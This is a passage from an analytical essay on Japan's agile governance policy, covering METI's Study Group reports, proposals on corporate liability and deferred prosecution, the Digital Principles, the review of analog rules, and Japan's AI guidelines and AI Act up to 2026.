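The proposal is hardest to reconcile with the idea that punishment requires fault. Ver.4 blames a company for failing to account for an accident and learn from it, not for the accident itself. This is a reasonable ground for punishing concealment, but some in the Study Group thought deferred prosecution would require severe criminal liability for everyone connected with an accident. The law would then have to make many more people punishable so that prosecutors could spare most of them, and a small supplier might accept almost any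 terms to avoid a trial.

In November 2021, a member who strongly supported the idea asked how Japan would obtain democratic consent to it. The member said that other countries had similar arrangements for air and rail accidents, but that a comparable debate about medicine in Japan had stalled for lack of political backing. The reply was that the group had so far been assembling a toolkit and had not discussed consent enough, that it would need a story people could accept, and that attitudes to punishment change over time. This treats consent mostly as a matter of persuasion, but a bereaved family may understand the story and still want a trial.

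It is also unclear how much ordinary regulation would remain. Under the Update, as METI corrected it after the consultation, the law still imposes specific duties. But in Ver.4, METI expects regulation to become unnecessary where agile governance can be relied on to produce sound rules. For drones flying over houses, a binding safety limit seems wiser than waiting to see whether the incentives work.

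### Liability reform since 2022

Japan has not adopted the scheme in its later measures on AI. Ver.4, published in September 2025, is only a proposal. METI presents much of the criminal-law part as points that members raised, and acknowledges that keeping the present system is also an influential view.

METI was more cautious on civil liability. Another study group met four times between August 2025 and January 2026 and discussed a draft report at the fourth meeting, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments March 2026* (2026). METI published the resulting *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) on 9 April. The guidance clarifies how current law applies to AI but does not introduce strict liability or an exemption for unknown risks.

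Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *METI Publishes "Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability"*, explain that the guidance separates AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on in place of human judgement. In one example of the first type, a clothing company uses an AI-generated image without noticing that it closely resembles an existing one. The second type includes visual inspection of goods, where the questions are what the inspection contractor and the AI developer each owe. The guidance is useful to companies and victims, but it leaves courts to judge conduct case by case, which the Study Group wanted to move away from.

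The AI Act of May 2025 is even further from the Update's proposal on cooperation, under which refusing to cooperate after an accident would bring the heaviest sanctions. JD Supra's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* describes the bill as generally obliging companies to cooperate with government oversight, with no material penalty if they refuse.

Soft law comes closer to the Update's aim of rewarding good governance. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, updated in March 2026, are not binding, but Kitahama Partners' *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026) describes them as becoming a de facto standard. The law firm expects companies that follow them to face less risk of liability after an accident. That gives companies a reason to govern themselves well, although a court would still decide whether they had been careful enough.

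Officials and industry have worked on the data needed to investigate automated vehicle accidents. At a meeting in the Digital Agency's *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era*, participants discussed recording driving data to find the causes of accidents and collecting data on near misses to prevent further accidents. One concern was that indiscriminate collection would gather useless data and miss important data. The Update's information hub would face the same problem, and METI had not specified what data the hub should hold.

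## Regulatory reform across the Japanese government, 2021 to 2026

METI has no authority over most of the rules that agile governance would change, because other ministries regulate aviation, medicine and building safety. In November 2021 the government set up the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee, which could address those rules. The prime minister chaired the committee, which was to plan digital, regulatory and administrative reform together. On 24 December the Cabinet approved the committee's five Digital Principles as part of a wider digital plan.

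Under these principles, procedures should run digitally from start to finish, without requiring paper, visits or in-person checks. The government should adopt private companies' technology to make its services easier to use. Public and private systems should be able to exchange data, and both sectors should share basic infrastructure such as digital identity. Under the remaining principle, Agile Governance, regulators should specify the result they want instead of a fixed procedure, supervise using the available data, and keep updating and improving.

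A rule may require someone to inspect a bridge or chemical plant in person. Under the Agile Governance principle, the rule would instead state which defects the operator has to find. The operator could then use sensors, which METI expects to be safer for inspectors and more accurate. The regulator could also read the sensor data and tighten the rule if cracks still went unnoticed.

In a footnote to the Update, METI describes this principle as agile governance in a narrow sense, limited to the processes of regulation. The principle is for officials, whereas in the Update companies, markets and communities run their own cycles. It provides for updates to rules and supervision but does not mention reconsidering the goals, which the Update includes in the outer loop of its cycle. It also does not mention participation, so a ministry could fully comply by replacing a visual check with a camera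 after consulting only the camera's manufacturer.

### How the idea reached the committee

Suga, the METI director who had warned about unenforceable guidelines, presented the draft principles to the Study Group in November 2021. The plan was to sort existing regulations by type, revise them together and check new laws against the principles. According to METI's minutes, a member strongly supported including agile governance because Cabinet approval would presumably bind every ministry. Suga agreed and said that the separate group on systems of systems was also contributing ideas to the committee. People there had also found the term "agile governance" ambiguous, so Suga asked the members what the principle should contain.

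At a meeting in January 2022, a member said the principle reflected the thinking of the earlier reports. According to METI's record, Suga closed the meeting by telling members that some of them now served on the committee or in its secretariat, and that their community had moved to the centre of policy.

Suga made the remark while thanking the members, so he may have been generous. Still, the shared name and the overlap in people are good evidence that the Study Group got agile governance onto the committee's agenda. They are weaker evidence that it supplied the content, because the OECD had already adopted a recommendation in October 2021 that covered nearly all of the Japanese principle: regulation by outcome, rules that can adapt to change, and enforcement based on data.

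### Why the principles omit human rights

At the November meeting, a member asked why the draft did not mention human rights or privacy when worries about the harm from digitalisation were growing. Suga answered that the principles were a list of points to check when revising regulations, and that social values were important but the committee had kept them separate.

That answer is reasonable for a rule that demands a paper form, but it works less well when a device replaces a person. For example, an official who visits a care home once a year sees little of the residents' private lives, but a camera installed in place of the visit could record the residents every day. The revision would then create the privacy problem, and the checklist does not prompt anyone to consider it.

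A commenter in the public consultation on the Update raised a related concern that the report prioritized innovation, which the commenter saw as only a means, over people's varied ideas of happiness. METI replied that happiness and freedom remained the ultimate goals, though the five Digital Principles mention neither.

Ver.4 addresses rights in its discussion of automated government. The last stage in Japan's plans for digital services is "ambient" administration, in which software analyses data and provides support without anyone having to apply. This could help people who miss out on benefits because they cannot manage the paperwork. But algorithms would take over work that officials now do by interpreting legal texts, and judges may lack the expertise to tell whether an algorithm is correct. METI therefore wants the state to practise agile governance more conscientiously than private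 companies do, with proper deliberation among the people concerned.

### Exceptions for companies that ask

The Update presents three of Japan's existing programmes for adjusting rules to new technology as opportunities for companies to take part in designing regulation. A company that is unsure whether a rule covers its business can ask in advance through the gray zone procedure. If current rules make a new technology or business model difficult, a company can apply to the regulatory sandbox to run a trial that the regulator has certified, and the results may lead to a change in the rules. Under the third programme, a company proposes a special measure and, if it ensures safety by other means, gets an exemption that applies only to that company.

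Of these procedures, the sandbox is closest to the agile method because it produces evidence before officials rewrite a rule. But a company has to start each of them, and a resident who thinks the rules on delivery drones are too lax has no equivalent procedure. An exemption for one company also leaves its competitors under the old rule until they apply too.

High-pressure gas plants normally have to shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, plants that use new technology such as real-time sensor data and have an advanced risk management system can qualify as "super-certified" facilities. These may run for up to eight years without stopping, but must still carry out inspections.

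This is probably the best example in the Update, because the company gets something valuable in return for governing itself well. In Ver.4, METI adds a milder case from the National Tax Agency, which may wait longer between audits of companies whose tax governance it rates as good. METI gives no accident figures for the gas plants, so it is unclear whether they are as safe as before. The scheme is three years older than Ver.1, so Japanese regulators evidently did not need the theory of agile governance to work this way.

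### Revising the rules

The committee mainly targeted what officials call analog rules, which require paper, visits or someone's physical presence. The review covered roughly 10,000 provisions, and in June 2023 the Diet passed an omnibus act to support it. METI argues in Ver.4 that revising these rules together is part of agile governance because it removes obstacles that keep companies from managing risks and answering for them in their own way. Another government committee has worked on a "technology map" to help ministries replace the methods that old rules prescribe.

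Officials also check new bills for their fit with digital methods. METI reports that they examined every bill submitted to the extraordinary Diet session of 2022. It does not report how many bills changed as a result, which would better show whether the check matters.

Companies may not use the freedom that a rule change gives them. According to METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第17回 議事録* (2022), a member who worked with companies told the Study Group in September 2022 that a few had begun to consider digital checks on building sites and digital maintenance in factories. The member said their next problem would be who is responsible for an accident. By July 2026 the government was still working on adoption. The Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council's *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要* (2026) lists the remaining tasks on analog rules as spreading information about technology that the revised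 rules allow and encouraging changes to local ordinances.

Product approval is harder to reform than a visual check. A certificate usually covers a fixed design, so a manufacturer may be unable to fix a security hole quickly. In Ver.4, METI suggests certifying a company's methods of governance where possible, and cites an American trial with makers of medical software that it considers somewhat successful. Until June 2023, a working group of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council also discussed approvals for aircraft, building materials and wireless equipment. METI would make up for lighter approval with measures such as real-time monitoring, immediate reports of serious incidents and a duty to help investigators. Manufacturers could then fix faults sooner, but the regulator would have to trust versions of a product it had never examined.

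Updating rules also requires officials to admit that a rule was wrong. In May 2022 a working group on administrative reform urged the government to give up the "myth of infallibility", the belief that the administration must never make mistakes. METI cites patent law as a better model. In 2021 the courts overturned 38% of the decisions challenged in invalidation and similar cases, and the authorities revise their examination standards in response. A member said in September 2022 that in most other fields, suing the state is hardly a realistic choice for a Japanese company.

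### Loosening rules while sanctions stay weak

At the same meeting, Inatani, the law professor behind the proposals on deferred prosecution, made a more basic criticism of the reform. Inatani said that Japanese officials respond to each new problem by adding rules in advance but keep the penalties for breaking them limited, so the burden falls on good companies that worry about their reputation, while bad ones carry on much as before. Masakazu Masujima, a lawyer in the group, said that officials rarely punish companies, which comply anyway because they fear publicity and pressure from their peers. Masujima doubted that this could last as business becomes more global.

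Another member argued that vague requirements and official discretion make up for the weak sanctions. If so, a ministry that replaces its detailed rules with a broad goal may remove what has been compensating for those sanctions. Officials would have to strengthen sanctions at the same time, as the Study Group wanted. The government went ahead with revising analog rules, but the scheme for sanctions and liability is still a proposal.

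Members also doubted that the agile method suits every system. One asked the group to provide criteria for when to use it and when to keep the conventional approach. Such criteria would help a ministry more than another general statement of the model, because a mistake in a booking app is much easier to reverse than one in a gas plant.

### New bodies and a new reason for reform

The advisory committee lasted less than two years. The government abolished it on 6 October 2023, according to the Digital Agency's *デジタル臨時行政調査会(廃止)*. The Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council has since led reform across ministries. A study group at the agency examines whether rules and systems fit the Digital Principles, according to the agency's page on the *デジタル関係制度改革検討会*.

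METI's Study Group has kept its connections to other government groups. Inatani, apparently the same law professor, became chair of the agency's group at its eighth meeting, in April 2025. Shishido, the Study Group's vice chair, and Katsuya Uenoyama, a member who runs the AI company PKSHA Technology, attended the reform council's meeting on 7 July 2026 (Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council, 2026).

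The government now gives population decline as its main reason for reform. The minister in charge, Hisashi Matsumoto, began with it when he presented the council's plans in December 2025. In *デジタル行財政改革の今後の取組方針について* (2025), Matsumoto expects the working-age population to fall from about 74 million in 2022 to 55 million in 2050, and wants to rebuild regulation so that digital technology can do as much as possible. A shortage of workers is a good reason to let drones inspect bridges, but it gives ministries little reason to reconsider a rule's goals or include residents in the discussion. The Digital Principles had already left out both of these parts of the Update.

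### The Study Group after September 2022

The Study Group met twice more in the 2022 financial year, in December and February, while a working group under Shishido met four times to discuss sanctions and liability. METI also took the model abroad. Japan led a working group on an agile governance guidebook for Agile Nations, a network of seven countries, using the Update as the basis for discussion. METI told the Study Group in December that the response had been quite favourable. In April 2023 the G7's digital and technology ministers, meeting in Japan, endorsed agile, distributed and multi-stakeholder governance of new technology.

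METI hired the consultancy Mizuho Research & Technologies to run the meetings and study how agile governance works in practice. The firm's *令和４年度デジタル取引環境整備事業 調査報告書* (2023) lists six cases. Two concern the law on digital platforms, and the others cover accident investigation in telecommunications, American certification of medical software, private enforcement of data protection, and deferred prosecution. METI did not publish the findings. Members had asked for cases that companies could learn from, but judging by their titles, these would have been more useful to lawmakers.

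By March 2023 the consultants had also translated a draft of the fourth report and laid it out, ready for public comment. METI took another two and a half years to publish it as Ver.4. The published version covers some later events but still discusses the EU's AI regulation as a draft, although the EU had adopted it in 2024. This is inconsistent with the group's own argument for rapid updating. The delay also meant that Japan wrote its main AI guidelines and passed its AI Act before the public could read the group's fullest account of what should support them.

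### AI guidelines and the AI Act

AI policy has taken more from the Update's model than the Digital Principles did. The Update lists METI's 2021 guidelines on putting AI principles into practice among the tools that promote agile governance. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, completed in April 2024, adopt the cycle by name and advise companies to run it with other stakeholders. But these guidelines are not binding, so a customer who suspects that a company has skipped the evaluation step cannot use them to demand an evaluation.

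In Ver.4, METI takes the spread of AI rules as a sign that agile governance matters more than ever. It notes that those who worked on the guidelines, and on the G7's Hiroshima Process for generative AI, agreed that involving many stakeholders is important. This is weak evidence, since many people favour broad consultation without accepting the rest of the model.

In September 2022, a member raised a practical concern about METI's AI work. The member said that in Europe, technical standards serve as guidelines under the law, and the bodies that write them work closely with the international committee on AI standards. METI was cooperating through an international partnership that had no formal link to that committee. Without such a link, a Japanese company could follow its government's guidance and still have to prove its compliance again in Europe.

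The AI Act of May 2025 also favors soft law but contains much less of the agile governance model. It leaves much of the policy to a basic plan, which the government can revise faster than a statute. This fits the model, but the act does not require companies to run the agile governance cycle, and it offers no leniency after an accident to those that do.

The government is already reopening its AI rules, which is fast for Japan. As a Study Group member remarked in 2021, changing a system of regulation by law there usually takes more than ten years. In July 2026 the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council decided to become an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, and its secretariat is due to move to the Digital Agency in September. It is to carry out a fundamental review of the laws and guidelines on developing and using AI, together with the government's AI strategy headquarters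 and the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council. It presents the review as a way to spread AI through society, but under the Update's model, reviewers would first assess whether the existing rules had met their goals, including the protection of people whom AI might harm.
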